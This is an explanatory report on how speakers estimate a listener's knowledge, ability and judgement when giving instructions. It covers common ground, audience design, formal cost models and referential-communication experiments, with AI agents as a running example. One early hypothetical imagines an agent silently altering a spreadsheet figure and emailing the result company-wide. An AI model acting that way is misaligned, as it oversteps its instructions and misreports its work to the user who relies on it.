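# Giving instructions to a listener whose abilities the speaker does not know

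## What a speaker may not know about a listener

People often give instructions to listeners whose knowledge and abilities they can only estimate. If they say too little, the listener has to guess or ask, and saying too much wastes everyone's time. Since the 1960s, psychologists and linguists have studied how speakers make this estimate and how listeners cope with what speakers leave out. Computer scientists later studied the same questions for machines, most recently for AI agents, which use tools to carry out many-step tasks with little supervision.

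When a speaker says "tidy up the sales report and send it round", a longtime colleague who does this every month knows which file the speaker means, that "tidy up" means fixing the columns and deleting the margin comments, and that "round" means to the six regional managers. She has the password to the shared drive. If the March total does not match the sum of the regions, she can tell whether to correct a typing error or show the boss before anyone else sees it.

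A new colleague who understands every word of an instruction may still not know which of three files is the sales report. He can edit a spreadsheet but may not have access to the mailing list yet. A wrong total would be harder for him to deal with, because he has never seen how the boss handles such errors, and if he is sensible he will ask.

An AI agent probably has a wider vocabulary than either colleague and knows more about spreadsheets, but it won't know who the six managers are unless someone has written their names where it can read them. It can send email only if its user has given it the tools and permissions to do so, and the user may not remember whether they did. A speaker using it for the first time has little basis for predicting whether it will stop and ask about the wrong total, or change the figure without saying so and email the result to the whole company.

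A speaker may be unsure of a listener's knowledge (words, facts, the context of the task), ability to carry out the task, or judgement, meaning how well the listener works out what the instruction left unsaid. A listener may have one of these without the others, and a lack of each calls for a different remedy. The speaker can supply a missing fact in a few more words, but rewording an instruction won't give a new colleague access to a mailing list. Poor judgement is the hardest to deal with, because the speaker would have to foresee and fill every gap in the instruction.

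Theories of requests have considered the hearer's ability for half a century. The philosopher John Searle held that a proper request requires the hearer to be able to do the act and the speaker to believe so. Cohen and Perrault (1979), in *Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts*, rewrote Searle's conditions as rules by which a computer could plan what to say. Their rules depend on the speaker's beliefs rather than the hearer's actual ability. A speaker may plan a request once she believes that the hearer can do the act and that he believes he can. The hearer can do an act if its preconditions hold. For example, John must be in a room before he can walk out of it. Similarly, an agent needs a mail account before it can send email, and a user who wrongly thinks it has one will make a well-formed request that the agent cannot carry out.

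In 1985, Francik and Clark ran experiments on how people word a request to address the obstacle most likely to stop the listener from complying. According to the documentation of Linglib, a linguistics software library, these obstacles concerned the listener's willingness and ability, and ability included knowledge, memory and perception.

Most laboratory work deals only with what listeners know. *Audience design*, a set of University of Edinburgh lecture notes, frames the debate as whether speakers design what they say for a particular addressee and whether they consider which information is shared and which is private. Grodner and Adler likewise describe the speaker's job as separating what she alone knows from what both people know. A speaker could do this well and still guess badly whether a piece of software can open an attachment or will notice that a total looks wrong. Extending these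 findings to ability or judgement therefore requires separate evidence.

### Common ground

Common ground is what two people both know or assume, and take each other to know or assume. The second half of this definition is the difficult part. *Definite reference and mutual knowledge* (Clark and Marshall, 1981) illustrates the difficulty with a story about the Roxy, a cinema showing a different Marx brothers film every night. Ann wants to ask Bob whether he has ever seen "the movie showing at the Roxy tonight", by which she means *Monkey Business*. What does she have to be sure of before she asks?

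If Ann wants to mention tonight's film to Bob, she must know that it is *Monkey Business*. But suppose that they read the early edition of the newspaper together, which listed *A Day at the Races*, and that only Ann saw the correction in the late edition. Bob will think of the wrong film, so Ann must also know that Bob knows. Suppose instead that Bob saw the correction and circled it in red, and that Ann later saw his circle without his knowing. He will assume that she still believes the early edition, and will again think of *A Day at the Races*. Ann must therefore know that Bob knows that Ann knows. Clark and Marshall add two more rounds, with a pencil mark and a mirror, and show that the series can continue forever. For each thing Ann must be sure of, Bob must be sure of its counterpart, and Ann must then be sure that he is.

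If each check takes even a moment, Ann will never get her question out. Yet people produce such phrases in a few seconds.

Perhaps people check the first few levels and assume the rest hold. Clark and Marshall accept that this would rarely fail and that people may sometimes do it, but they doubt that it is the normal method. Anything beyond the fourth level, they write, "can be obliterated by one glass of decent sherry". Even the first four levels contain many separate propositions. The entry on common ground in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science counts 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 for two people, and more than 11,000 for a guide with nine tourists.

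Their main objection is that a person can have evidence that supports every level equally well, and then has no reason to check the levels one at a time. If Ann and Bob had read the correction together, Ann's memory of that moment would be about the best evidence she could have that Bob knows that she knows, and equally good evidence for every level above.

This is their way out, which they adapt from the philosophers David Lewis and Stephen Schiffer. Ann and Bob sit at a table with a candle between them, each looking at the candle and at the other. Ann assumes that Bob is paying attention, that he is doing so at the same moment as she is, and that he is rational enough to draw the conclusions she draws. From there she could work out as many levels as she liked, and so she need not work out any. Put generally, two people mutually know some fact *p* if there is a basis *G* (here, the scene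 at the table) such that:

1. both have reason to believe that *G* holds;
2. *G* indicates to both that the other has reason to believe this too;
3. *G* indicates to both that *p*.

Speakers judge what a listener knows mainly from the community, surroundings and conversation the two share. Speakers also combine these bases, and each one requires them to assume something without proof.

| Basis | Example in an office | What the speaker takes on trust |
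|---|---|---|
| Shared community | "the VAT return", to a fellow accountant | Both know that they belong to the community, and everyone in it knows the thing |
| Shared surroundings | "this column", while both look at the screen | The listener is rational and is attending at the same moment |
| Shared conversation | "the second chart", a minute after the speaker described it | The same, and that the listener understood the description and remembers it |
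| A combination | "the legend", after talk of a chart | The same, and that the listener knows that charts have legends |

Clark and Marshall describe a trade-off in which the weaker a speaker's evidence of what a listener knows, the stronger the assumptions the speaker must make. The old colleague was in the room when the boss named the six managers. With the new colleague, the speaker has to rely on what anyone in the trade would know.

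The assumptions speakers make about human listeners may not hold for machines. Early computer models avoided this problem. Clark and Marshall point out that in Terry Winograd's 1972 program, the person commanding a simulated robot knew everything the robot knew. Users of current systems cannot assume that they know everything the system knows. The encyclopedia entry observes that chatbots have no home towns, degrees or employers and share no community with people except that of English speakers, so a nuclear physicist will wonder whether she can bring up quarks. Current models can discuss quarks, but the physicist still cannot judge their other abilities as she would a person's. If a stranger at a party knows about quarks, she can infer a good deal about his training and what else he can do. The same answer from an AI agent supports much weaker inferences, since the agent may know the physics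 and have no idea which department its user works in.

### Fitting the words to the listener

Audience design means shaping an utterance to fit what the speaker believes about the listener. In a simple example from *Audience Design in Meaning and Reference* (Clark and Murphy, 1982), a speaker calls a man "Aloysius" only when the listener knows that this is his name. Clark and Murphy add that listeners count on such tailoring. In another example, Anne mentions "the man you met yesterday" to Pierre, who met several men yesterday. Anne knows about only one of them, Jacques, and Pierre concludes that she means Jacques because she would not have used the phrase unless he could work out whom she meant. A speaker can leave a great deal out when the listener reasons like this, which is also why "send it round" works on the old colleague.

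A speaker needs some idea of the listener to tailor what they say. Clark and Marshall suggest that people keep a kind of diary of what they have done with whom and a kind of encyclopedia with chapters for each community, and consult the relevant parts when they turn to a new listener. For example, if Ann has just told Bob her theory about the Marx brothers at a cocktail party and then turns to her cousin Charles, who hasn't heard it, she has to start again from the beginning.

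Later researchers call this picture a partner model, meaning the speaker's beliefs about what a particular listener knows and can do. A manager who thinks that the office's AI agent can read spreadsheets but cannot send email has a partner model of it, even if she is wrong. Work on voice interfaces usually defines the term more narrowly. *Cross-Cultural Validation of Partner Models for Voice User Interfaces* (2024) quotes a definition in terms of beliefs about a partner's "communicative ability", and Doyle, Clark and Cowan (2021), in *What Do We See in Them?*, divide those beliefs into competence and dependability, human-likeness, and flexibility. (This is Leigh Clark, not the Herbert Clark cited elsewhere in this report.) *The Partner Modelling Questionnaire* (2023) notes that partner models are also said to shape what people expect a machine to be able to carry out. A fluent agent could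 therefore mislead its user about its other abilities, since talking well and getting a job done are separate skills.

### Checking, mending and leaving open

Partner models are often wrong, and people in conversation also rely on grounding, the exchange of evidence by which speaker and listener establish that something has been understood. In an example of recorded talk from Clark and Brennan's *Grounding in Communication* (1991), Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She says, "Have a car?", he says, "Yeah," and she then answers no. On Clark and Brennan's account, Alan had not managed to ask his question until Barbara showed that she had understood it. They grade a listener's progress from not noticing that anyone spoke, to noticing, to hearing correctly, to understanding what the speaker meant. The scale does not cover whether the listener can do what was asked. A colleague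 may fully understand a request and still lack access to the mailing list needed to carry it out.

The amount of evidence a speaker needs that the listener has understood depends on the purpose. Clark and Brennan say people aim for understanding that is "sufficient for current purposes". A nod might be enough for tidying the columns, but a careful speaker would want to hear the list of recipients read back before the report goes to customers.

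Repair is anything either person does to fix or prevent a misunderstanding. In an example from Clark and Marshall, Ann says she ran into Ralph the other night, Bob asks who Ralph is, and she explains that he is the guy who works in their clinic. She could also have anticipated the question and explained who Ralph was when she first mentioned him.

An instruction is underspecified when it leaves open something that affects whether the result is what the speaker wanted. "Send it round" is underspecified because it leaves open who should receive the report. The sentence also leaves open whether to fix the tables before the charts, but that gap does not count because nobody minds which comes first. Cohen and Perrault give a more extreme example, in which the speaker says only "The door". The hearer sees that the door is shut, that the speaker's arms are full of groceries and that she wants to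 be on the other side, so he opens it.

Listeners fill such gaps constantly, mostly without noticing. Clark and Murphy point out that no beer has been mentioned before the second sentence of "Marie took some picnic supplies out of the car. The beer was warm." The listener assumes that the beer was among the supplies. That guess is harmless if wrong, but a wrong guess about who should get the sales figures might do a good deal of harm, so some tests of AI agents now deliberately withhold details of that sort.

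### The referential communication task

Most of the experiments on these questions use a version of the referential communication task, in which one person describes items so that another can pick them out or arrange them. Robert Krauss and his colleagues devised it in the 1960s. In Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's version (*Referring as a collaborative process*, 1986), two students sit at tables with an opaque screen between them. Both have the same 12 cards, each showing a different tangram figure, an abstract shape that may look a little like a person or an animal. One student, the director, has the cards in a target order, in two rows of six. The other, the matcher, has them in a random order. The director must get the matcher to arrange their cards in the target order quickly and accurately.

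The figures have no agreed names, so the director has to invent descriptions without being sure how the matcher will interpret them. One director described a figure that resembled a skater as "the person ice skating that has two arms?", with the rising tone of a question. Clark and Brennan use the remark to illustrate a speaker who does not know enough about the listener to word a description properly, so offers a version and invites the listener to object.

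In the card-matching task, the experimenter knows the right answer and can count errors, words and turns. Every matcher can pick up a card, and the intended card is always on the table, so researchers can learn little about ability from the task, and the matcher only has to judge which of a dozen cards the director means. Researchers have varied almost everything else. They have silenced the matcher, hidden some of the objects from one participant, and told the director that the partner behind the screen is a computer.

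## Models of how much to say

Formal models of how much to say assign separate penalties to extra detail and to failure, and average over the kinds of listener the speaker might be talking to.

### Weighing extra words against failure

Suppose a manager has to ask someone in another office to send out the sales report. The listener may be an expert, who has done this before, or a novice. A short instruction costs 1 unit of effort, a long one costs 4, and a failed task costs 10. Experts always succeed. Novices succeed 20% of the time with the short instruction and 90% of the time with the long one. (All these numbers are invented.)

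If *p* is the probability that the listener is a novice, the short instruction has an expected cost of 1 + (0.8 × 10)*p*, or 1 + 8*p*, because it fails only for the 80% of novices who can't manage with it. The long instruction has an expected cost of 4 + (0.1 × 10)*p*, or 4 + *p*. The two are equal when *p* is about 0.43, and above that the long instruction has the lower expected cost. A manager who thinks there is a one in three chance that the listener is a novice should therefore send the short instruction, even though it will fail about a quarter of the time.

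The threshold depends heavily on the penalty for failure. If the penalty for a mistake is 100, perhaps because the report goes to customers, the long instruction is worth sending once *p* passes 0.04. If the penalty is only 4, the long instruction is never worth sending.

In the model so far, a novice who gets stuck fails. Suppose instead that he always asks for help, and then succeeds 90% of the time. If his question costs 2 and the extra detail costs 3, getting stuck now costs 6 on average (2 + 3, plus a one in ten chance of losing 10). The short instruction is then the better choice unless the listener is very likely to be a novice. But some novices won't notice that they have misunderstood, and if only half notice, the short instruction loses much of its advantage.

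| What stuck novices do | Expected cost of the short instruction | Short instruction wins up to |
|---|---|---|
| All fail | 1 + 8*p* | *p* = 0.43 |
| Half notice and ask | 1 + 6.4*p* | *p* = 0.56 |
| All notice and ask | 1 + 4.8*p* | *p* = 0.79 |

The manager therefore has to guess both how much her listener knows and what he does when he is stuck. In the table, his behaviour is fixed, though he too has to decide whether a question is worth asking. If he lacks access to the mailing list, he will fail with either instruction, and the long one wastes 3 units.

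A short instruction may also mean extra work for experts, because they have to work out what it left unsaid. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) measured this extra work for coding agents by removing sections from the specifications of five programming tasks. The cuts had no credible effect on how often the agent solved a task. But when the agent was set to do little reasoning, removing the acceptance scenarios, which describe how the finished software should behave, added 20.1% to the number of turns it took. At the maximum setting the increase was only 2.1%, since the agent reasoned at length whatever the specification contained. A run cost about 56 cents at that setting and 12 cents at the low one. The agent solved four of the five tasks at least 98% of the time, so the cuts might still cause failures on harder tasks. In the office example, if experts needed 1 unit to fill the gaps,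 the short instruction would take 2 + 7*p* units and the threshold would fall from 0.43 to 0.33.

### Describing someone to unknown readers

In practice the speaker does not know *p* and has to estimate it from what she can observe. Kutlak, van Deemter and Mellish (2016), in *Production of Referring Expressions for an Unknown Audience*, describe a 1968 experiment in which a student named Kingsbury asked pedestrians in Boston the way to a local department store. The pedestrians gave longer and more detailed directions when he said he was from out of town, and also when he did not say so but spoke with a Missouri accent.

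A writer can't use readers' accents to judge what they know. Kutlak and colleagues built a program for this situation. It describes a famous person so that an unknown reader can guess the name. They first collected 215 descriptions from 29 people, who completed the sentence "This person was the…" for someone who would get one guess. Everyone who described Thomas Edison mentioned the light bulb. From such patterns they concluded that a good description avoids obscure facts, such as who was Warden of the Royal Mint in 1696, and facts true of everybody, such as having arms and legs.

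Many of the descriptions were over-specified, meaning that they contained more than was needed to single out one person. One identified Ernest Hemingway by three of his novels, any of which would have been enough for a reader who knew it. The writer could not tell which novels the reader knew, so naming only one would have been risky. In a later test, about 55% of people knew that Hemingway wrote *For Whom the Bell Tolls*. If a reader had an independent 55% chance of knowing each of the three novels, he would have a 91% chance of knowing at least one. The real gain is probably smaller, because people who know one Hemingway novel are more likely to know the others, so a writer might do better to mention one novel and the Nobel Prize.

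The usual program for choosing a description, Dale and Reiter's Incremental Algorithm of 1995, goes through a fixed list of attributes, adds each one that rules out some other object, and stops when only the intended object is left. Suppose it has to describe a large red chair, and the other objects are a small red chair and a small brown chair. It adds "red", which rules out the brown chair, then "large", which rules out the small red one, and stops. This works if the listener knows every fact in the program's database, as they would if the chairs were in front of them. When the program describes a famous person, it may stop at a fact that few listeners would recognise.

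Kutlak and colleagues replaced this procedure with three heuristics. One of these, the knowledge heuristic, estimates how widely known a fact is from the number of web pages that mention it. The researchers compared four ways of turning page counts into a score, using the answers of 204 people who marked statements about ten historical figures as true, false or "don't know". In the table, count(*n*, *f*) is the number of pages containing both the name *n* and the fact *f*.

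| Measure | Formula | Correlation with what people knew |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | count(*n*, *f*) | 0.67 |
| Probability of the name given the fact | count(*n*, *f*) / count(*f*) | −0.06 |
| Probability of the fact given the name | count(*n*, *f*) / count(*n*) | 0.67 |
| Adjusted mutual information | √count(*n*, *f*) × log₂[P(*n*, *f*) / (P(*n*)P(*f*))] | 0.63 |

The probability of the name given the fact did badly, probably because it is high for any fact that belongs to only one person, however obscure. The researchers chose plain frequency for its simplicity and tested it again on 61 fluent English speakers with a new set of famous people. Its rank correlation with the percentage who knew each fact was 0.73. Fussell and Krauss had found an average correlation of 0.67 for people's own estimates of what others know, though they used a different kind of correlation. Page counts are still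 sometimes misleading. For example, more pages mentioned that Einstein was German than that he was a physicist, but fewer people knew he was German.

Page counts alone would favour "scientist" over "physicist", since more people know the vaguer fact. The unexpectedness heuristic corrects for this by favouring rare facts. An older measure, discriminatory power, gives the share of other entries that a fact rules out, or (*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1) when *n* of *N* entries share the fact. In DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, it scores "scientist" at 0.9962 and "astronaut" at 0.9998, which hardly separates them. The new score compares a fact *B* with the type of thing described, *A*, which here is "person":

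unexpectedness = [P(*AB*) / (P(*A*)P(*B*))] ÷ √[P(*A*)P(*B*)P(not *A*)P(not *B*)]

The part before the division sign measures how much more often the fact and the type occur together than they would by chance. The part after it shrinks as the fact becomes rarer, which raises the score. "Person" scores 11, "scientist" 89 and "astronaut" 430. The evidence for this heuristic is weaker than the evidence for page counts. The researchers had tried more than 30 published measures, none of which reliably predicted which facts people would find interesting, and they devised this one for use with the knowledge score.

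The termination heuristic determines when the program stops adding facts to a description. As the program adds facts, it searches the web for pages that match the description. The first few facts sharply reduce the number of matching pages, and later ones reduce it less, so the program stops when another fact would make little difference. It used 3.41 facts on average, compared with 3.35 in the human descriptions. The researchers had set the threshold using part of the same collection, so a close match was to be expected.

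The complete program works as follows:

1. It scores every fact about the person for knowledge and for unexpectedness.
2. It rescales both scores to run from 0 to 1, combines them and ranks the facts.
3. It takes the highest-ranked fact left and checks the termination heuristic.
4. It either stops there or adds the fact and returns to step 3.

For the final test, 60 Americans read descriptions of 100 famous people and tried to name them. The descriptions came from five sources: the complete program, the Incremental Algorithm, the one-line summaries in DBpedia, a postgraduate student who could look things up, and a simpler version of the program that always used three facts. Each source's descriptions received about 300 readings. The percentages below leave out readers who did not know the person or had the name on the tip of their tongue.

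| Source of the description | Correct | Correct, without name clues | Failures from unknown facts | Failures from vagueness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia summary | 29% | 28% | 55 | 104 |
| Incremental Algorithm | 26% | 27% | 136 | 21 |
| New program, always three facts | 41% | 34% | 106 | 7 |
| New program, complete | 47% | 42% | 94 | 10 |
| Postgraduate student | 82% | 79% | 33 | 2 |

The Incremental Algorithm failed mostly because it used facts that readers did not know, and the DBpedia summaries failed mostly because they said too little. Some descriptions gave away part of the name, such as one of John Lennon that mentioned the musical *Lennon*. Without those people, the complete program still did reliably better than the Incremental Algorithm, but the three-fact version did not. The difference between the two versions of the new program was not statistically significant, so the value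 of the termination heuristic is uncertain. The student did much better than the program, which was therefore still missing much of the skill.

The program estimates the knowledge of one broad audience, people who use the English-language web. Kutlak and colleagues suggest that it could estimate what football or ballet experts know from those experts' writings. They also point out that the program can look up whether Hemingway was American but not whether he wrote more novels than short stories. The program does not consider how much a failed description would matter, so it would describe a man the same way for a pub quiz and a police appeal.

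### When words may mean something else to the listener

Kutlak's readers might not know a fact, but the program assumed that they understood the words. A family of models called rational speech act models can drop that assumption. In the basic version, as *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) describes it, the speaker imagines a listener who takes words literally, and she favours utterances that would convey her meaning to him at little cost. Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, write the usefulness of an utterance *u* for pointing out an object *o* as

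*U*(*u*; *o*) = (1 − *w*) × log *L*(*o* | *u*) − *w* × *c*(*u*)

Here *L*(*o* | *u*) is the probability that the imagined listener picks the right object, *c*(*u*) is the penalty for the utterance (based on its length, say), and *w* is the weight the speaker puts on brevity. The more useful an utterance is, the more likely she is to choose it, though she does not always choose the most useful one.

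The basic version assumes that speaker and listener give each word the same meaning. A doctor who says "sclerotic aorta" to a new patient can't assume this. Hawkins and colleagues therefore give the speaker a probability for each set of meanings the listener might have, and the speaker averages the usefulness of each utterance over all of them. The office example averages over experts and novices in the same way.

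Their simulations show why such a speaker starts with long descriptions. She wants to point out one of two objects and has two words that might do it, each with a 55% chance of meaning the right object to the listener. If she uses one word, she has a 45% chance of misleading him. If she uses both, she misleads him only when both words mean the wrong object to him, a probability of 0.45², or about 20%. About half the time the two words contradict each other, leaving him with an even chance of picking correctly. Because the model uses logarithms, misleading him counts as much worse than telling him nothing.

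Suppose that a misled listener still has a 1% chance of picking the right object, and set *w* to 0.24, as in the simulation. One word then scores −1.82 and two words −1.45, so two words are better. If the speaker later becomes 95% sure of each word, the second word adds only 0.12 to the score by improving the listener's chances, but its length still subtracts 0.24, so she drops it. In 1,000 simulated conversations in which the speaker learned from the listener's choices, the average description shrank from about 1.5 words to about 1.

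The same method applies when the speaker doesn't know what the listener can see. A woman helping a friend spot her dog in a park might say "the little terrier with the blue collar" even though she can see only one dog, because her friend may see others. Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman (2018), in *The division of labor in communication*, model a speaker who averages over the objects that might be hidden from her but visible to her listener. In their experiment, speakers did give more informative descriptions when part of the display was hidden from them. They also argue that how hard each person tries to take the other's perspective should depend on how hard they expect the other to try.

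Srinivas, Landau and Wilson (2017), in *Adapting to a listener with incomplete lexical semantics*, criticise the basic model for assuming shared word meanings. They tested what speakers do when a listener lacks two very common words, "left" and "right". Forty-eight people typed descriptions of a marked shape for a simulated listener and saw which shape it chose. For half of them, the listener understood everything except "left" and "right", and guessed when a description relied on those words alone. The speakers were not told this. Those with the fully competent listener relied on "left" and "right" alone in 69% of descriptions in the first third of the experiment and 73% in the last third. With the other listener, the rate fell from 57% to 42%. Speakers adapted quickly when they had another way to describe the shape, such as saying it was inside a box. They adapted less when the shapes differed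 only in horizontal position, although "first" and "last" would have worked.

To explain this pattern, Srinivas and colleagues used a simpler model in which the speaker has no beliefs about the listener. Each kind of description has a weight, estimated mostly from what speakers say when nothing has gone wrong, and an error lowers the weight of "left" and "right" by a fixed amount. At first the weights favour "left" or "right" over "first" or "last" by about seven to one. The penalty only halves those odds, so speakers who have just these two options mostly keep saying "left" or "right". When they can also say "in the box", the alternatives together become more likely than "left" and "right". For displays that offered such an alternative, the model's predictions correlated at 0.96 with what speakers wrote. But a speaker in this model learns only to avoid certain words, and could not work out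 that a listener who is confused by "left" may also have trouble with "clockwise".

Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, give the speaker a fuller model of the partner, with three parts. Identity covers what a partner of that age or background usually means and which words they use for it. Fidelity is how reliably the partner connects words with meanings, and knowledge is how much the partner knows about the world. The speaker picks the utterance with the lowest total of two penalties, one for the risk that this partner will miss the meaning and one for the effort or oddness of the words. This is close to the rational speech act formula, except that the imagined listener is a specific, fallible partner.

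According to this model, a speaker should add detail for a partner of lower fidelity, but only up to a point. She might say "the cup" to a competent adult and "the red cup on the table" to a small child, because each extra description gives the child another chance to understand. If the partner understands almost nothing, another description barely helps, and she should go back to "the cup". Likewise, if the long instruction in the office example helped novices only 40% of the time, it would cost 4 + 6*p* and never be worth sending. Wu and Cai present this rise and fall in detail as a prediction for others to test.

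They treat a language model as a partner with high fidelity and low knowledge, and expect people's estimates of its knowledge to rise as models improve. This describes an office AI agent poorly. Their knowledge setting covers general knowledge of the world but not common ground, such as who the six regional managers are. In their worked example, it also has no effect on how many descriptions the speaker uses, so a user who followed their model would be brief with any agent that seemed good with language, whether or not it knew the managers' names. They also use one fidelity value for both how well a partner speaks and how well it understands, though they acknowledge that a fluent machine may still mishear.

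The speaker in their model also works from a single best estimate of each quality, so she does not allow for the chance that she is wrong about her partner. This matters most when the failure cost is high. In the office example with a failure cost of 100, a manager who is 90% sure the listener is an expert, and plans only for an expert, will send the short instruction at an expected cost of 9, even though the long one would have cost 5.

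Hawkins and colleagues simulate a speaker who allows for different listeners but learns about them only from the objects they pick. They leave clarifying questions to future work. In both models, the listener can fail only by misunderstanding, so neither covers a listener who understands but cannot do the task.

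## Experiments in which the listener cannot reply

A speaker who weighs extra words against the risk of failure needs to estimate her listener's abilities. Psychologists test how good these estimates are, and whether speakers act on them, by looking at what speakers say before the listener has answered. In some experiments the speaker talks into a tape recorder. In others the listener can reply, but the researchers analyse only the speaker's first turn.

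### How well people estimate what others know

Pedestrians in Boston gave Kingsbury longer directions when he seemed to be an outsider than when he used a local accent, so a few seconds of speech were enough to change what they thought he needed. Their guesses may have been wrong, since a man with a Missouri accent may have lived in Boston for twenty years. Kingsbury could not check the guesses against what such men usually know.

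In 1992, the psychologists Susan Fussell and Robert Krauss showed Columbia University students pictures of 15 public figures, such as Woody Allen and George Bush. The students named the people they recognised and estimated how many Columbia undergraduates could name each one. The true percentages ranged from 0% to 93%, and the average estimates correlated with them at 0.95. Even students who could not name a person estimated fairly well how many others could (a correlation of 0.70, against 0.82 for those who could). *I Know What You Know* (Lau, Chiu and Hong, 2001) summarises this work and reports a repeat of it in Hong Kong.

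These are correlations between group averages, and averaging cancels much of the error in individual guesses. A speaker has only her own guess, so the average correlation for individuals is a better guide to how accurate she will be. Kutlak and colleagues quote a figure of 0.67 for this from Fussell and Krauss.

Lau and colleagues showed 98 students at the University of Hong Kong slides of 30 landmarks, ten each from Hong Kong, Macau and New York. The students named the ones they knew, then estimated what percentage of their classmates would know each landmark. The correlation between the estimated and actual percentages was 0.94, almost the same as in New York. The students therefore put the landmarks in nearly the right order, but their estimates were too high, averaging 40% when an average of 27% could name a landmark.

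| Landmark | Named it correctly | Average estimate | Estimate by those who named it correctly | Estimate by those who named it wrongly | Estimate by those who gave no name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisboa Hotel, Macau | 88% | 87% | 90% | 83% | 58% |
| Tai O Pier, Hong Kong | 41% | 45% | 57% | 53% | 29% |
| Guia Lighthouse, Macau | 12% | 32% | 51% | 30% | 29% |
| Cheung Chau, Hong Kong | 1% | 39% | – | 56% | 21% |
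| Washington Square, New York | 1% | 34% | – | 65% | 20% |

Part of the overestimate comes from the way Lau and colleagues measured knowledge. The students guessed how many classmates would "know the place", but a classmate counted only if he wrote down the right name, and some surely recognised Cheung Chau without being able to name it. There were also 12 landmarks, out of 30, that hardly anyone could name, so nearly any wrong guess about those had to be an overestimate.

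The level still matters to a speaker, because she has to decide whether her listener is likely enough to need the long instruction. In the office example, the long instruction was worth sending once the chance that the listener was a novice passed 43%. Students who misnamed Washington Square thought on average that 35% of their classmates would not know it. With a 43% threshold, they would have given the short instruction, even though almost nobody in their audience could name the place.

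The last three columns of the table show egocentric bias, the tendency to assume that others know what one knows. Lau and colleagues fitted a line to each group's estimates. For a landmark that half the students could name, the lines predict an estimate of about 65% from a student who named it correctly and about 40% from one who gave no name. Students who gave a wrong name estimated about as high as those who gave the right one, so the estimates depended on whether students thought they knew the name.

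Some gap of this kind is reasonable. Suppose that half of all facts are known to 80% of people and the other half to 20%, and that a speaker can't tell which kind a given fact is. If she knows the fact, there is an 80% chance that it is one of the widely known ones, so her best estimate of how many people know it is 68%. If she doesn't know it, her best estimate is 32%. Her own knowledge is evidence about other people's, and she should use it if she has nothing better to go on. In a 1999 review of this research, the psychologist Raymond Nickerson similarly argued that people take their own knowledge as a first model of a stranger's and then adjust it for whatever they learn about him. He thought people go wrong mainly because they adjust too little.

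### Whether speakers act on the estimate

Speakers might accurately estimate what a listener knows but ignore the estimate when they speak. To test this, Fussell and Krauss had directors describe the same 15 public figures to a matcher, who picked out the right picture. Directors used fewer words in their first turn for people whom more students were expected to recognise, but the correlation was only −0.28. With everyday objects such as tools and kitchen utensils, the correlation was stronger, at −0.66. Squaring the correlations gives the share of the variation in length that the estimates accounted for, about 8% for public figures and 44% for objects.

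Lau and colleagues offer several reasons for the weak result. A politician's fame can change between the day one group estimates it and the day another group describes her, whereas a whisk stays about as familiar. Fussell and Krauss also analysed only the descriptions that gave the correct name, which excluded many of the longest. Directors also often gave only a name, however obscure the person was. Fussell and Krauss suspected that the directors were too busy watching for the matcher's reaction to think about what he knew. Lau and colleagues thought it more likely that directors who knew a name overestimated how many others did, and so expected the name to be enough.

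If speakers put less care into a first turn because they expect a reply, their words should match their estimates of the listener more closely when no reply is possible. Lau and colleagues asked 19 students to record descriptions of the 30 landmarks in Cantonese, so that another student from the same campus could pick each one out of the full set of pictures. Every picture had the landmark's name on the back, so any speaker could use it, and the researchers analysed all the descriptions, whether or not they included the name.

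Landmarks with higher estimated familiarity tended to get shorter descriptions (a correlation of −0.68, close to the −0.66 that Fussell and Krauss had found for objects). Speakers also used the name more often for landmarks that the first group of students had expected people to know (a correlation of 0.74). Descriptions of Hong Kong landmarks averaged 48 words, compared with about 60 for those in Macau and New York.

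The directors in New York seem to have considered what their listeners knew, even though those listeners could have asked questions. But we can't conclude that replies make no difference to the first turn, because the two experiments used different items and different rules about which descriptions to count. Lau and colleagues warn against comparing the correlations directly.

Four Hong Kong residents then listened to the recordings and tried to pick out the landmarks. They were right 93% of the time and did about equally well with long and short descriptions. Lau and colleagues took this as a sign that speakers had given each landmark roughly the detail it needed. It may also mean that the task was easy. The average description was 56 words long, and a listener who can see the pictures can find a white lighthouse on a hill without knowing its name. The scores would have been much the same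 if speakers had said far more than necessary about every landmark.

Keysar (1997), in *Unconfounding Common Ground*, raises a deeper problem with experiments of this type. When a speaker uses information that she and her listener both have, she may be using it because they share it or simply because she has it. Researchers who overlook this may credit sharing for an effect of the speaker's own knowledge. Keysar argues that, to show that sharing matters, an experiment must keep the speaker's information constant and vary only whether the listener has it too.

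By this standard, the landmark correlations are weak evidence. More students know the Statue of Liberty than the Guia Lighthouse, but the statue may also be easier to describe, and speakers who know it well may find the right words sooner. Kingsbury's experiment meets the standard better because the destination stayed the same and only the apparent listener changed. Keysar also approves of a comparison in which Fussell and Krauss had speakers describe the same tools and kitchen utensils to a man or a woman, after checking that students expected men to know more about the tools and women more about the utensils.

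Achim, Fossard and colleagues (2015), in *Adjustment of speaker's referential expressions to an addressee's likely knowledge*, looked at whether speakers can make a fresh estimate of what the listener knows for each item. Forty French speakers each described pictures of ten film characters to a woman in her twenties, who had to put her own copies in the same order. In surveys, people had expected women of her age to know five of the characters, including Harry Potter and Gandalf, but not the other five, including Don Vito Corleone. The woman was a research assistant who saw the same ten pictures every time. To hide this, the researchers gave each speaker a sealed envelope and said that she had never done the task with that set.

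Speakers gave more information about the characters the assistant probably did not know. Most of the increase was in physical description, which they usually added to the film title or the character's name. The increase was larger among speakers who scored higher on a test of working out what people in short stories believe, want or feel. Achim and colleagues took into account whether each speaker had seen the films, which deals with part of Keysar's objection. But every speaker had the same kind of listener, so speakers may have described Corleone and Gandalf differently for reasons unrelated to her. The assistant also ignored any film title or name for the five less familiar characters, and a speaker who noticed this early could have changed his later descriptions in response.

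Keysar had already helped design an experiment that meets his own standard. In *When do speakers take into account common ground?*, Horton and Keysar (1996) had speakers describe an object while a second object was in view, and varied whether the listener could see the second one too. In an example on the University of Edinburgh's *Common Ground* page, the speaker describes a triangle and the second object is a smaller triangle. If both people can see the smaller one, "the large triangle" makes sense. If only the speaker can see it, "the triangle" is enough, and a listener who hears "large" may wonder what the speaker is comparing the triangle with.

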